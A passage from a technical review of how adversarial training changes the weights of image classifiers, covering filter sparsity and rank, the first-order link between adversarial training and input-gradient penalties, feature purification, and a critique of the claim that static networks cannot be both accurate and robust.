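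One network had five hidden layers of 20 units each and classified MNIST digits, and the other had two convolution layers of 32 filters and classified Fashion-MNIST clothing. With a budget of 0.05, adversarial training lowered both effective sparsity and effective rank in some layers of the MNIST network, most clearly in the first. In the convolutional network, effective sparsity fell substantially in both layers, but effective rank fell only slightly in the second.

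This sparsity result appears to contradict Gavrikov and Keuper, who found fewer near-zero slices in most layers of robust networks, but the two studies measure sparsity differently. Effective sparsity is 3 for a slice of nine equal weights and 1, the lowest possible value, for a slice with only a central weight. Gavrikov and Keuper don't count the centre-only slice as sparse, because its central weight is not near zero. Their networks were also far larger and mostly trained on harder datasets. The two studies partly agree about first layers, where adversarial training often leaves isolated central weights.

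The clear effect in the first MNIST layer may be partly due to the dataset. Some border pixels are black in every MNIST training picture. Their input is always zero, so the weights attached to them get zero gradient and, without weight decay, keep their random starting values throughout standard training. This fits Langenberg and colleagues' description of the standard first layer as looking like noise. An attacker can brighten the border pixels, so adversarial training should tend to shrink these weights. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border.

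Training length is another possible cause. Langenberg and colleagues made their robust networks by continuing to train the standard ones on adversarial pictures, so the robust networks had more training. The clean accuracy of the MNIST network rose from 95.08% to 96.89% after further training with PGD, which suggests that the standard network hadn't finished improving. Goldblum and colleagues found that effective rank in their own networks was higher at the random start than after training. Extra training could therefore lower the rank even without adversarial pictures.

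Goldblum and colleagues retested both claims, that robust networks have low-rank weights and that low-rank weights make networks robust, with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found that neither held. They lowered the rank of trained networks by repeatedly replacing each layer with a low-rank approximation and retraining. They raised the rank by reducing the largest singular values. They then measured robust accuracy under 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255.

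| Adversarially trained ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No change to rank | 79.37% | 35.38% |
| Raised rank | 80.00% | 35.55% |
| Lowered rank | 78.34% | 33.68% |

Lowering the rank reduced clean accuracy by about one point and robust accuracy by about two, the opposite of what Langenberg and colleagues would predict. The differences are small, and the paper doesn't report their spread over repeated runs. In standard networks, raising the rank cut accuracy under a weaker attack (budget 1/255) from 31.98% to 22.01%, while lowering it made almost no difference. The two papers also compute rank differently for convolutions. Langenberg and colleagues arrange a layer's filters as a matrix, while Goldblum and colleagues use the singular values of the whole convolution as it acts on an image. Still, the retest by Goldblum and colleagues deserves more weight because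 it used a realistic network and a harder dataset. Wei and colleagues cite the low-rank finding but not the retest.

Adversarial training can also change the rank of a layer's outputs differently from the rank of its weights. Lamb and colleagues trained five-layer networks on MNIST and examined a layer of 30 units near the input. For each digit class, they divided the sum of the singular values of the layer's outputs by the largest one. This ratio ranged from 2.87 to 3.74 in the standard network and from 3.91 to 6.84 after PGD training. They conclude that adversarial training makes a network compress its inputs less. Langenberg and colleagues estimated how much information the hidden layers contain about the input and reached the opposite conclusion. Both studies used small networks on MNIST, so neither dataset nor scale explains the disagreement. The most likely reason is that they measured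 different quantities.

### Concentrated singular values and vulnerability

*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason why low-rank weights might even reduce robustness. It studies layers in which a few singular values, or a few filters, are much larger than the rest. Engineers like such layers because they can delete the small parts to save computation. But an attacker can aim a perturbation at the few dominant directions, which the layer amplifies most.

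The argument needs only a few lines of algebra. Let a matrix W have h singular values, the largest being σ₁. Suppose the k largest make up a share 1 − r of the total, and each of these k is at least (1 − s) × σ₁. Then

k × (1 − s) × σ₁ ≤ (1 − r) × (σ₁ + … + σ_h) ≤ (1 − r) × √h × ‖W‖_F

where ‖W‖_F is the Frobenius norm. Dividing by k × (1 − s) gives an upper limit on the spectral norm:

σ₁ ≤ (1 − r)/(1 − s) × √h/k × ‖W‖_F

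For a fixed Frobenius norm, the limit rises when fewer singular values dominate (a smaller k) or when the dominant ones are more unequal (a larger s). For example, the singular values (3, 3, 3, 3) and (5, 3, 1, 1) both give a Frobenius norm of 6, but the greatest possible stretch is 3 for the first set and 5 for the second.

The experiments support this. Barsbey and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST and added a penalty on the sum of the singular values, which makes a few of them dominate. They reset the Frobenius norm after every step so that the penalty couldn't simply shrink the weights. Robust accuracy fell sharply as the penalty increased. It also fell in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 when they made a few filters dominate, using a penalty that does not depend on the scale of the weights. Adversarial training with a budget of 8/255 raised robust accuracy overall, but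 robust accuracy still fell as the filters became more unequal.

Langenberg and colleagues had used the same penalty on singular values, often together with one on absolute weights, and their networks became harder to fool. This is probably because they did not hold the size of the weights fixed, and both penalties shrink the weights as well as concentrating them. Barsbey and colleagues describe the same tension for an ordinary penalty on filter norms, which makes the network less sensitive by shrinking the weights but more sensitive by concentrating them, with the effect of concentration eventually becoming the larger of the two.

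Under the new account, shrinking the largest singular values should make a network more robust, but it made the standard ResNet-18 of Goldblum and colleagues less robust. They did not hold the weight scale fixed, and batch normalisation enlarges a layer's outputs again after the singular values are reduced, which may amplify previously weak directions. The experiments of Barsbey and colleagues isolate concentration better, but they produce it deliberately, so they do not establish that adversarial training works by making singular values more equal.

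### Smoother filters on ImageNet

*The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) compared standard and robust versions of three ImageNet classifiers. It found that individual channels in the robust networks tended to detect smoother patterns, simpler features such as colours and textures, and fewer kinds of input. It also measured the total variation of the weights, which is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring weights. For example, the total variation is 0 for the row (1, 1, 1) and 4 for (1, −1, 1).

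| Architecture | Mean total variation, standard | Mean total variation, robust | Robust accuracy of the robust network |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 110.20 | 63.59 | 22.27% |
| GoogLeNet | 36.53 | 22.79 | 31.23% |
| ResNet-50 | 18.35 | 19.96 | 36.11% |

The filters became much smoother on average in AlexNet and GoogLeNet but slightly rougher in ResNet-50, which was the most robust of the three. Lower average total variation is therefore not necessary for robustness. Total variation also scales with the weights. Batch normalisation follows the convolutions in ResNet-50 and in the PyTorch version of GoogLeNet, so part of the change in those networks could come from rescaled weights rather than a change in smoothness.

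AlexNet has no batch normalisation, and a further test suggests that the robust version's smoother filters do affect how the network works. Chen and colleagues added mild random noise to photographs and measured the total variation of the first layer's outputs before and after. The total variation hardly changed in the robust AlexNet but rose in the standard one. Each network was compared with itself, so a difference in weight scale is unlikely to explain the result. The robust network's first layer removed pixel-level noise, although its training had included only adversarial perturbations.

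By contrast, Gavrikov and Keuper's drawings show smoother slices in the standard network. Those slices came from the last convolution layer of a CIFAR-10 network, whereas the clearest pictures from Chen and colleagues show 11-by-11 filters from the first layer of an ImageNet network, where the perturbed pixels enter directly. Adversarial training may well smooth early filters and diversify late ones.

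### Rescaling, training settings and random seeds

Some published statistics stay the same when every weight in a layer is multiplied by the same positive number. Batch normalisation also cancels a separate factor for each filter, but fewer statistics stay the same when each filter is rescaled separately.

| Statistic | One factor for the whole layer | A different factor for each filter |
|---|---|---|
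| Spread of filter means | Changes | Changes |
| Frobenius and spectral norms | Change | Change |
| Total variation | Changes | Changes |
| Effective rank and effective sparsity | Same | Change |
| Concentration of singular values or filter norms | Same | Changes |
| Share of near-zero slices | Same | Changes |
| Variance entropy of slices | Same | Changes |
| Divergence D between slice patterns | Same | Same, unless slices cross the near-zero threshold |
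| Orthogonality of filters | Same | Same |

Two perpendicular filters of length 1 have an effective rank of 1.41. Shrinking one of them to length 0.1 lowers the effective rank to about 1.09, even though batch normalisation restores the original outputs. Scaling every filter to length 1 before computing the rank would avoid this.

The "second-order statistics of weights" in *S2O* are a different kind of quantity from filter means, norms and ranks. The method treats the weights as random variables scattered around their trained values and tries to reduce the correlations between their deviations. It estimates these correlations partly from the layer's input signals on clean and adversarial pictures, so the trained filters alone are not enough to compute them. Its penalty is normalised and doesn't depend on the scale of the signals. The gains in robust accuracy from *S2O* are therefore little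 evidence of whether filter means, norms or ranks matter.

A sound comparison also requires training both networks with the same weight decay, learning-rate schedule, data and number of steps. Chen and colleagues downloaded their standard networks and trained the robust ones themselves, so adversarial training may not have been the only difference. Matching the settings won't match the weight scales exactly, because adversarial training also changes the size of the gradients that weight decay works against. The comparison therefore also needs statistics that don't change when the weights are rescaled.

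Each kind of training needs several runs with different random seeds, and the gap between standard and robust networks should exceed the variation among networks trained the same way. Gavrikov and Keuper's repeated runs give a rough estimate of this variation for slice patterns, but there is no such estimate for the histograms of filter means.

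## Adversarial training as a penalty on the input gradient

Wei and colleagues attribute the narrow histograms of robust networks to gradient regularisation. For a small perturbation budget, adversarial training minimises nearly the same quantity as standard training with an added penalty on the size of the input gradient. The penalty changes each weight update, so the two kinds of training generally produce different weights. This part of the argument is sound, but it does not show that the filter means should move closer together. The approximation also gets worse as the budget grows.

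### From the worst perturbation to the size of the gradient

Let g be the input gradient at a picture x with d pixel values. For a small perturbation δ, a first-order Taylor expansion treats the loss as a straight slope:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

The attacker wants the added sum to be as large as possible while every entry of δ stays between −ε and ε. The entries do not restrict one another, so the attacker can maximise each product separately, by moving each pixel value by the full ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. Each value then adds ε × |g_i|, and

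max over δ of L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|)

The sum in brackets is the 1-norm of the gradient, written ‖g‖₁. For example, if g = (0.3, −0.1, 0.02) and ε = 0.1, the worst perturbation is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and the loss rises by about 0.042. Perturbations of the same size with random signs would, on average, add nothing to the loss.

A different kind of budget leads to a different norm. If the attacker may choose any δ whose ordinary length is at most ε, the best choice points along g, and the loss rises by ε times the length of g, or about 0.032 in the example. The general rule uses the dual norm, which is the largest value of g·u over all u of size at most 1:

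‖g‖_* = max of g·u, where ‖u‖ ≤ 1

For a budget in the p-norm, the dual norm is the q-norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. A per-pixel budget has p = ∞, so q = 1.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, derived this rule and connected it to training. If half the training loss comes from clean pictures and half from perturbed ones, then to first order training minimises the clean loss plus ε/2 times the dual norm of the input gradient. If all of the loss comes from perturbed pictures, as in PGD training, the factor is ε. When the limit on the perturbation is on its ordinary length, the penalty is the one Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991 as double backpropagation. They hoped it would improve accuracy on new data.

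They also tested the approximation by training many copies of a network with six convolution layers on CIFAR-10, using gradient penalties, one-step perturbations or PGD perturbations at various strengths. The average size of the input gradient predicted almost exactly how vulnerable a network was, whichever method had been used to train it. All the methods also gave similar trade-offs between accuracy and vulnerability. However, the attacks could change a pixel value by only 0.5% of its range, or about 1.3 levels out of 255, roughly a sixth of the usual limit for CIFAR-10. The input gradients were also much larger on test pictures than on training pictures, so some of the penalty's effect did not carry over to new data.

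Xie and Huo (2025), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation*, give precise conditions for the approximation. If the gradient is uniformly continuous and its average dual norm is finite, the error in the average loss becomes negligible compared with ε as ε approaches zero. This result describes the limit and doesn't quantify the error at 8/255. Networks with ReLUs don't meet the conditions, because their gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off.

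### Linear models and one training step

In a linear classifier part of the approximation becomes exact. Let the labels be y = 1 and y = −1, let the score be w·x, and let the loss be log(1 + exp(−m)), where m = y × (w·x) is the margin. The margin is positive when the classifier is right. The worst perturbation lowers every input by ε in the direction that supports the correct label, so the margin falls by exactly ε‖w‖₁, however large the budget:

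worst loss = log(1 + exp(−(m − ε‖w‖₁)))

The loss is still a curved function of the margin, so adding ε times the norm of the loss gradient is an approximation even here.

This formula resembles the L1 penalty, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss and tends to set weights to zero, but here the norm is inside the logarithm. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, point out that this changes how it acts. Once the classifier is confidently right about a picture, the loss is nearly flat and the norm hardly matters, while an ordinary L1 penalty keeps shrinking the weights. With a large budget, most pictures stay on the steep, nearly straight part of the loss, where the two penalties act alike. Galloway and colleagues observed this in a classifier for handwritten threes and sevens with a budget of 0.25, in which few non-zero weights remained by the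 time training left the steep part of the loss.

A single training step shows the effect on strong and weak features. Take x = (1, 0.05), y = 1, w = (0.5, 0.5), ε = 0.1 and a step size of 1. For this loss, a step adds s × y × x to the weights, where s = 1/(1 + exp(m)) is the classifier's probability for the wrong label.

In standard training, the margin is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525, which makes s = 0.372. The step adds 0.372 × (1, 0.05), or (0.372, 0.019).

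In adversarial training, the attacker first changes x to (0.9, −0.05). This lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁ = 0.1, to 0.425, and raises s to 0.395. The step adds 0.395 × (0.9, −0.05) = (0.356, −0.020).

For comparison, the last row of the table replaces the attack with the first-order penalty, ε times the 1-norm of the input gradient.

| Training loss | Change in first weight | Change in second weight |
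|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.372 | +0.019 |
| Adversarial | +0.356 | −0.020 |
| Standard plus gradient penalty | +0.358 | −0.017 |

The second input supports the correct label by only 0.05, so the attacker's budget of 0.1 is enough to reverse its sign. Its weight therefore grows in standard training and shrinks in adversarial training. The first input is ten times as large as the budget, and its weight grows almost equally in both. The gradient penalty closely reproduces the adversarial step, as expected when the budget is small and the score is linear.

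### Weak features over many pictures

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, extended this calculation from one example to the average over a dataset. They measured the strength of feature i by a_i, the average of y × x_i, after shifting each feature so that its averages in the two classes lie at equal distances on either side of zero. For a feature that is independent of the others once the label is known, and whose weight is not zero, their theorem reduces to

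average growth of |w_i| in one step ≤ c × (a_i × sign(w_i) − ε)

Here c is the average slope of the loss on the perturbed examples, which is never negative, and growth means movement away from zero. If a weight has the correct sign but its feature is weaker than ε, the right-hand side is negative and the weight shrinks on average. It shrinks faster the further the feature's strength is below ε. A weight at exactly zero instead moves by c × a_i in the direction of the feature. A weak feature's weight can therefore leave zero in one step and return in the next, so with a fixed step size it should hover near zero.

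Chalasani and colleagues analysed one step because they found the final weights too hard to characterise. Xie and Huo described the final weights for a family of models that includes linear and logistic regression. If an input has no true effect, adversarial training with a per-pixel budget can set its weight to exactly zero with positive probability, even as the amount of data grows without limit. Budgets on ordinary length don't have this effect. The result requires the budget ε to shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. Image classifiers normally keep the same budget however many pictures they train on, so the result doesn't apply to them directly.

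Deep networks also differ from linear models in how weights relate to inputs. In a linear model each weight belongs to one input, so sparse weights mean that few inputs influence the output. Chalasani and colleagues measured this influence with integrated gradients, which divides a network's output among its inputs, and scored its sparseness from 0 to 1. In logistic regression on a table of mushroom characteristics, adversarial training and an L1 penalty each raised the score by 0.06. In a convolutional network on MNIST, adversarial training raised it by 0.06 and the L1 penalty by only 0.004. They infer that sparse influence in deep networks doesn't necessarily come from sparse weights. It is therefore unclear what the linear theorem implies for convolutional filters.

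### Different expected weights in the theory of Wei, Zhao and Li

Wei and colleagues apply the first-order argument to deep networks in eight equations. Equation 1 defines the adversarial loss as a mixture:

L_adv = α_nat × L(x, y) + α_adv × L(x + δ, y)

If α_nat and α_adv sum to 1, expanding the second term to first order gives L(x, y) + α_adv × δ·∂ₓL, where ∂ₓL is the input gradient (Equation 2). Maximising over δ within the budget, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had done, then turns δ·∂ₓL into ε‖∂ₓL‖_q (Equation 3).

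The remaining equations concern the weights. Equations 4 and 5 are ordinary gradient descent with learning rate η, one for each loss. Equations 6 and 7 take the expected weights after a single step from initial weights w₀, which have the same mean and variance in both networks:

E(w_nat) = E(w₀) − η × E(∂L/∂w₀)

E(w_adv) = E(w₀) − η × E(∂L_adv/∂w₀)

Subtracting one from the other gives equation 8:

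|E(w_adv) − E(w_nat)| = α_adv × ε × η × |E(∂‖∂ₓL‖_q / ∂w₀)|

The published version has an extra η on the left and lacks the absolute value on the right, but these slips don't affect the argument. In the logistic example, with α_adv = 1, the penalty changes the two weights by −0.014 and −0.036 relative to standard training (the differences between the first and last rows of the table).

Equation 8 is a reasonable approximation for one step of PGD training with a small budget. Wei and colleagues also apply it to TRADES, where it fits less well. The second term of TRADES does not use the true label. With the usual cross-entropy loss, this term is smallest when the perturbed picture equals the clean one, so its gradient there is zero. The first-order term therefore vanishes, and the remainder grows with ε² and depends on curvature.

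A larger problem is that equation 8 compares means, while the histograms of Wei and colleagues differ in width. The mean and the width can change independently. Suppose that a layer's weights are −0.2 and 0.2, and a penalty shrinks both by 10%, to −0.18 and 0.18. The spread falls, but the mean stays at zero, so comparing means would show no effect. In the logistic example, adversarial training lowers the average weight but slightly widens the spread. The two weights are 0.353 apart after the standard step and 0.376 apart after the adversarial step.

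To predict the spread, the theory would need a different quantity. If P is the penalty term, α_adv × ε‖∂ₓL‖_q, then for a small learning rate its effect on the variance after one step is roughly

−2η × covariance(w₀, ∂P/∂w₀)

The distribution narrows when this covariance is positive, that is, when the penalty tends to push large positive weights down and large negative weights up. Equation 8 contains the average of ∂P/∂w₀ but not its covariance with the weights.

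Batch normalisation makes a simple shrinking effect even less likely. Because it cancels any positive rescaling of a filter, such a rescaling also leaves the input gradient and the penalty unchanged. The derivative of the penalty in the direction of the filter itself must therefore be zero:

sum over the filter's weights of w_i × ∂P/∂w_i = 0

The penalty can rotate such a filter but cannot directly shorten it. It could lower the filter's mean by changing the balance of positive and negative weights. It could also affect the filter's length indirectly over many steps, by changing the size of the gradients that weight decay counteracts. Either effect might produce the narrow histograms, but Wei and colleagues don't derive either one.

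Their comparison also covers only one training step, whereas they trained their own CIFAR-10 networks for nearly 20,000 (100 passes through 50,000 pictures in batches of 256). After the first step, the two networks have different weights and compute their gradients at different points, so equation 8 no longer applies. Wei and colleagues add that the penalty lowers clean accuracy by making the network less sensitive to clean pictures, but they don't derive this link. They would need a separate argument to infer a limit on the architecture from the difference in weights.

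### Curvature and larger budgets

The first-order term grows in proportion to ε, while the second-order term, which captures curvature, grows with ε². Suppose that moving a distance t in the worst direction raises the loss by 2t + 50t², with pixel values between 0 and 1. At a distance of one pixel level (t = 1/255), curvature adds about 10% to the first-order estimate. At eight levels, it adds about 78%, so a penalty on the gradient at the clean image would miss much of the increase in loss.

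Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, give a bound that holds at every budget. For two classes, the logistic loss and a score function f,

average worst loss ≤ average clean loss + ε × average of ( max over δ of ‖∇f(x + δ)‖_* )

The maximum is taken over every picture within the budget, so the bound depends on the steepest slope anywhere near x. A network can have a tiny gradient at x and a large one two or three levels away, in which case penalizing the gradient only at x gives little protection. In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so the bound is ε times the dual norm of the weights.

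In a ReLU network, curvature takes the form of kinks, where a unit switches on or off and the slope changes abruptly. Between kinks, the output is an exactly linear function of the pixels. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, measured how far networks trained on CIFAR-10 depart from linearity as a perturbation grows. Their adversarially trained networks stayed close to linear out to about the budget used in training, even in the worst direction, while their standard networks were much less linear. Adversarial training thus makes the first-order approximation more accurate as it proceeds. The approximation is least reliable for networks without this training, including both networks at the starting point of equations 6 and 7.

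### The largest stretch and the product of layers

Roth and colleagues also replace the input gradient with a more informative quantity, the Jacobian. This matrix, J, contains the derivative of each of the network's outputs with respect to each pixel value. In a ReLU network with L layers it is a product:

J(x) = W_L × Φ_(L−1) × W_(L−1) × … × Φ_1 × W_1

The matrices W are the layers' weights, and each Φ is a diagonal matrix with a one for each unit that is active for the image x and a zero for each unit that is not. An operator norm of J is the largest factor by which J can stretch a small change in the image. If lengths are measured with the Euclidean norm, this is the spectral norm.

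Their theorem shows that a form of adversarial training is equivalent to a penalty on this norm. The equivalence requires the attack to maximise the distance between the outputs for the clean and perturbed pictures, instead of the usual loss on the label. The budget must also be small enough that no unit switches, and the attack's step size must tend to infinity, with the projection bringing each step back to the edge of the budget. In that limit PGD becomes the power method, which finds the direction of greatest stretch by repeatedly multiplying a vector by J and its transpose.

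The theorem helps explain why a gradient penalty might not be enough. Suppose a network has two inputs and two outputs, and J stretches the first input by 3 and the second by 1. If the loss at the clean picture depends only on the second output, the input gradient has length 1 and points along the second input, so it doesn't show the direction with a stretch of 3. An attack with several steps may still find that direction. Roth and colleagues conclude that gradient penalties and one-step adversarial training do not protect enough against iterative attacks.

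The penalty applies to the product rather than to individual weights. An output that depends on an input through weights of 0.5 and 1 has the same sensitivity as one that depends on it through weights of 5 and 0.1, but the histogram of each layer's weights would look quite different in the two cases. The switches also matter, because a large weight has no effect on pictures for which its unit is off. A penalty on J therefore doesn't determine the size or distribution of the weights in any one layer.

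Experiments support this. Roth and colleagues compared adversarial training with two penalties on a seven-layer convolutional network, tuning the penalties so that all three networks had the same clean accuracy. A penalty on the largest singular value of J at the training pictures reduced the singular values about as much as adversarial training did and gave the same robustness. A penalty on the largest singular value of each layer's weight matrix, computed without using any pictures, left the singular values of J almost unchanged and did little for robustness. This is a reason to doubt that a statistic of single layers captures what adversarial training does.

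### Feature purification

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) argue in *Feature Purification* that standard training already finds most of what a robust network needs, but leaves a small harmful component in each hidden unit's weights. In their theory, adversarial training mainly removes this component.

The proof covers two-layer ReLU networks and artificial data in which every input combines a few features from a long list. At each step of standard training, gradient descent adds to every unit's weights a little of the direction that best matches the labels on average. These additions build up into a "dense mixture" of many features. A clean input contains only a few features, so the mixture barely responds to it and clean accuracy does not suffer. But an attacker can add a little of every feature at once, and the mixture responds strongly to that.

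As a simplified example, suppose that 10,000 features are at right angles to one another, and that an input of length 1 contains 100 of them, each with strength 0.1 or −0.1. Each feature has its own unit, and a threshold removes any response below 0.02. A unit's weights are the sum of its own feature, with length 1, and the same mixture of all the features, with length 0.5. On a clean input, the mixture typically contributes about 0.005, which the threshold removes. A perturbation of length 0.1 along the mixture changes each feature by only 0.001, but it raises every unit's response by about 0.05. If these 10,000 false responses support the same label, they easily outweigh the 100 real features. Without the mixture, each unit would respond to the perturbation by only 0.001, which the threshold would remove.

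In this example, the cosine between a unit's weights with and without the mixture is about 0.89, so removing the mixture changes the weights only moderately. Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the same pattern in AlexNet and ResNet-34 by training each network on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and then continuing with adversarial training. For most units, they report a cosine of about 0.8 or more between the weights before and after the adversarial stage. The cosine between random starting weights and trained weights was mostly below about 0.2. During the adversarial stage, the robust accuracy of ResNet-34 rose from 0% to more than 42%, while its clean accuracy fell from above 80% to above 65%.

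These results suggest that a fairly small rotation of the weights can make a large difference to robustness, although a cosine of 0.8 still leaves 36% of the squared length at right angles to the original weights. The cosines are high partly because the robust network started from the clean one. There would be no reason to expect matching units in two networks trained from separate random starts.

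The theory differs from that of Wei and colleagues in its implications for accuracy. In the artificial data, the purified network is almost perfectly accurate on both clean and perturbed inputs, so removing the mixture does not reduce accuracy. The real ResNet-34 did lose clean accuracy, which purification as proved does not explain. The theory also does not predict a narrower distribution of filter means. A mixture with mostly positive or mostly negative weights would shift a filter's mean up or down, so removing such mixtures could narrow the histogram, but Allen-Zhu and Li did not test this.

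### Networks trained with an explicit gradient penalty

If adversarial training works mainly as a gradient penalty, a network trained with the penalty alone should be nearly as robust. For years the results on large datasets were disappointing. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, obtained much better ones on ImageNet. Their training loss was

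0.8 × L + 1.2 × (ε/σ) × ‖∂ₓL‖₁

with ε = 4/255. The constant σ = 0.225 corrects for the rescaling of pixel values before they enter the network. The network never saw a perturbed picture in this training. They used a Swin Transformer, a type of vision transformer, and compared it with one that had adversarial training with three-step PGD. Both started from the same kind of pre-trained network. The robust accuracies in the table are under AutoAttack.

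| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust, ε = 1/255 | Robust, ε = 2/255 | Robust, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training at the full budget, with about 60% of the computation. It also reduced clean accuracy by almost as much, which supports the view that a smaller input gradient and lower clean accuracy go together under current training methods. The gap in robust accuracy grew from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 4.5 points at 4/255, as one would expect if curvature matters more at larger budgets. Under a 100-step PGD attack, the gap kept growing beyond 4/255 but stayed below ten points. Some of the growth may have another cause, since adversarial training used a budget of 4/255 and might have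 achieved higher robust accuracy at smaller budgets if it had used a smaller one. A stronger penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.48% and lowered clean accuracy by another 1.5 points.

The type of activation was decisive. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took a pre-trained ResNet-50 and replaced its ReLUs with GeLUs or SiLUs, which have a similar shape but no kink. They trained the modified network briefly to repair it, then applied each method for 50 passes through the data.

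| Activation | Gradient penalty: clean | Gradient penalty: robust | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

With ReLUs, adversarial training worked well but the gradient penalty performed very badly. With smooth activations, the two methods came within three points of each other. ReLUs probably did worse because reducing the penalty by gradient descent requires the derivative of a derivative. A ReLU's slope jumps between 0 and 1, so gradient descent doesn't account for how the input gradient changes when a small change in the weights flips a unit. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did train ReLU networks successfully with gradient penalties, but they used a much smaller attack budget and so needed a weaker penalty.

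These results weaken Roth and colleagues' conclusion that gradient penalties can't protect against iterative attacks, at least for smooth networks and a budget of 4/255. They also suggest that the penalty and adversarial training are different methods. Adversarial training made a ReLU network robust, but the penalty did not. In the Swin Transformers, the two methods gave similar accuracies, but the input gradients on misclassified pictures were mostly large after adversarial training and more often small after training with the penalty.

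Robustness also depends on where in the image the gradient is concentrated, not only on its size. In another experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network to concentrate its gradients along the edges of objects, without penalizing their size. Its clean accuracy was 76.80% and its robust accuracy was 35.02%, about 60% of the robust accuracy reached with adversarial training.

A more recent method avoids input gradients. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) replaces the attack with a penalty on a small set of input directions, which are recomputed at each training step. For inputs with 784 values, the size of an MNIST picture, removing seven such directions from adversarial perturbations eliminated about two thirds of the perturbations' effect, while removing seven random directions eliminated almost none. Training took less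 computation than adversarial training with three-step PGD. At large perturbation budgets, however, multi-step adversarial training still differed substantially from this method, which also suggests that simple penalties work best for small perturbations.

These studies report accuracies and input gradients but not filter statistics, and nobody seems to have tested Wei and colleagues' explanation directly. A direct test would compare the filters of one architecture after standard training, training with a gradient penalty and adversarial training. A ResNet-50 with GeLUs would be suitable, because it has convolutional filters and both the penalty and adversarial training work on it. The test would need repeated runs, a scale-free measure of filter means and random starting weights, since starting from a shared pre-trained network would make the filters look alike. If the penalty alone made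 the histograms of filter means as narrow as adversarial training does, gradient regularisation would be a good explanation. If the histograms stayed wide while robust accuracy rose, narrow filter means would be a side effect of adversarial training that robustness doesn't require.

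## Whether different weights show that one architecture cannot be both accurate and robust

Wei and colleagues infer from the different weights of standard and robust networks that a static network can hardly be both accurate and robust. This doesn't follow, because a limit on the architecture would have to hold for every setting of its weights, not only the two that training found. In small examples, standard and adversarial training produce different weights whether or not the architecture forces a trade-off. There are also proofs that some architectures can express accurate and robust classifiers that standard training fails to find.

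### The argument at its strongest

The argument has five steps:

1. Standard and adversarial training give the same architecture differently distributed weights.
2. The difference follows from the training objectives, because adversarial training in effect adds a penalty on the input gradient. It is not an accident of one training run.
3. The penalty makes a network less sensitive to all changes in a picture, including those that distinguish one clean picture from another. Clean accuracy therefore falls.
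4. A static network applies the same weights to every picture, so it can't use one set for clean pictures and another for perturbed ones.
5. A static network can therefore hardly improve both accuracies, while a network that adjusts its filters to each picture might.

There is some evidence that one architecture cannot be both accurate and robust. Wei and colleagues found the gap in filter means in four architectures, and the robust networks from three training methods had similar histograms, which suggests that robustness needs a particular kind of weights. Published robust networks also have lower clean accuracy, on average, than standard ones. If all the accurate settings of an architecture's weights lay in one region and all the robust settings lay in a separate region, no static network with that architecture could be both accurate and robust.

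Wei and colleagues mostly call it "difficult", "hard" or "challenging", not impossible, for a static network to be both accurate and robust. If they mean that current training methods rarely find weights that achieve both, published results support them. But they also write of an "intrinsic limitation" of static networks and call the difference in weights a "necessary condition" for a better trade-off. These stronger claims hold only if the two regions do not overlap, and neither the histograms nor equation 8 addresses whether they do.

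### Almost any change in the loss moves the weights

The derivation of equation 8 works for any penalty P. If standard training minimises L and another method minimises L + P, then after one step from the same random start

|E(w_P) − E(w_nat)| = η × |E(∂P/∂w₀)|

Equation 8 is the special case in which P is the gradient penalty. The right-hand side is zero only if the average derivative of the penalty happens to be zero. Changing the training pictures has a similar effect. For example, many CIFAR-10 recipes mirror pictures at random, which changes the average gradient and therefore the weights. But this doesn't mean a static network can't classify both ordinary and mirrored pictures.

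Wei and colleagues describe a case in which different weights do no harm. They write that the extra term can help the network classify new pictures if the adversarial pictures lie within the distribution of clean pictures. Equation 8 gives different weights in this case too. Whether adversarial training reduces accuracy must therefore depend on how the perturbed pictures relate to the clean ones, but equation 8 has no term for that relationship.

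### Different weights without a trade-off

A classifier with two weights is enough to show that different weights don't imply a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The two training points are (1, 2) with label 1 and (−1, −2) with label −1. The classifier returns the sign of w·x, and an attacker may change each coordinate by up to 1.8.

In standard training, y × x = (1, 2) for both points, so every step adds a positive multiple of (1, 2) to the weights. Since the weights start at zero, their direction is always (1, 2).

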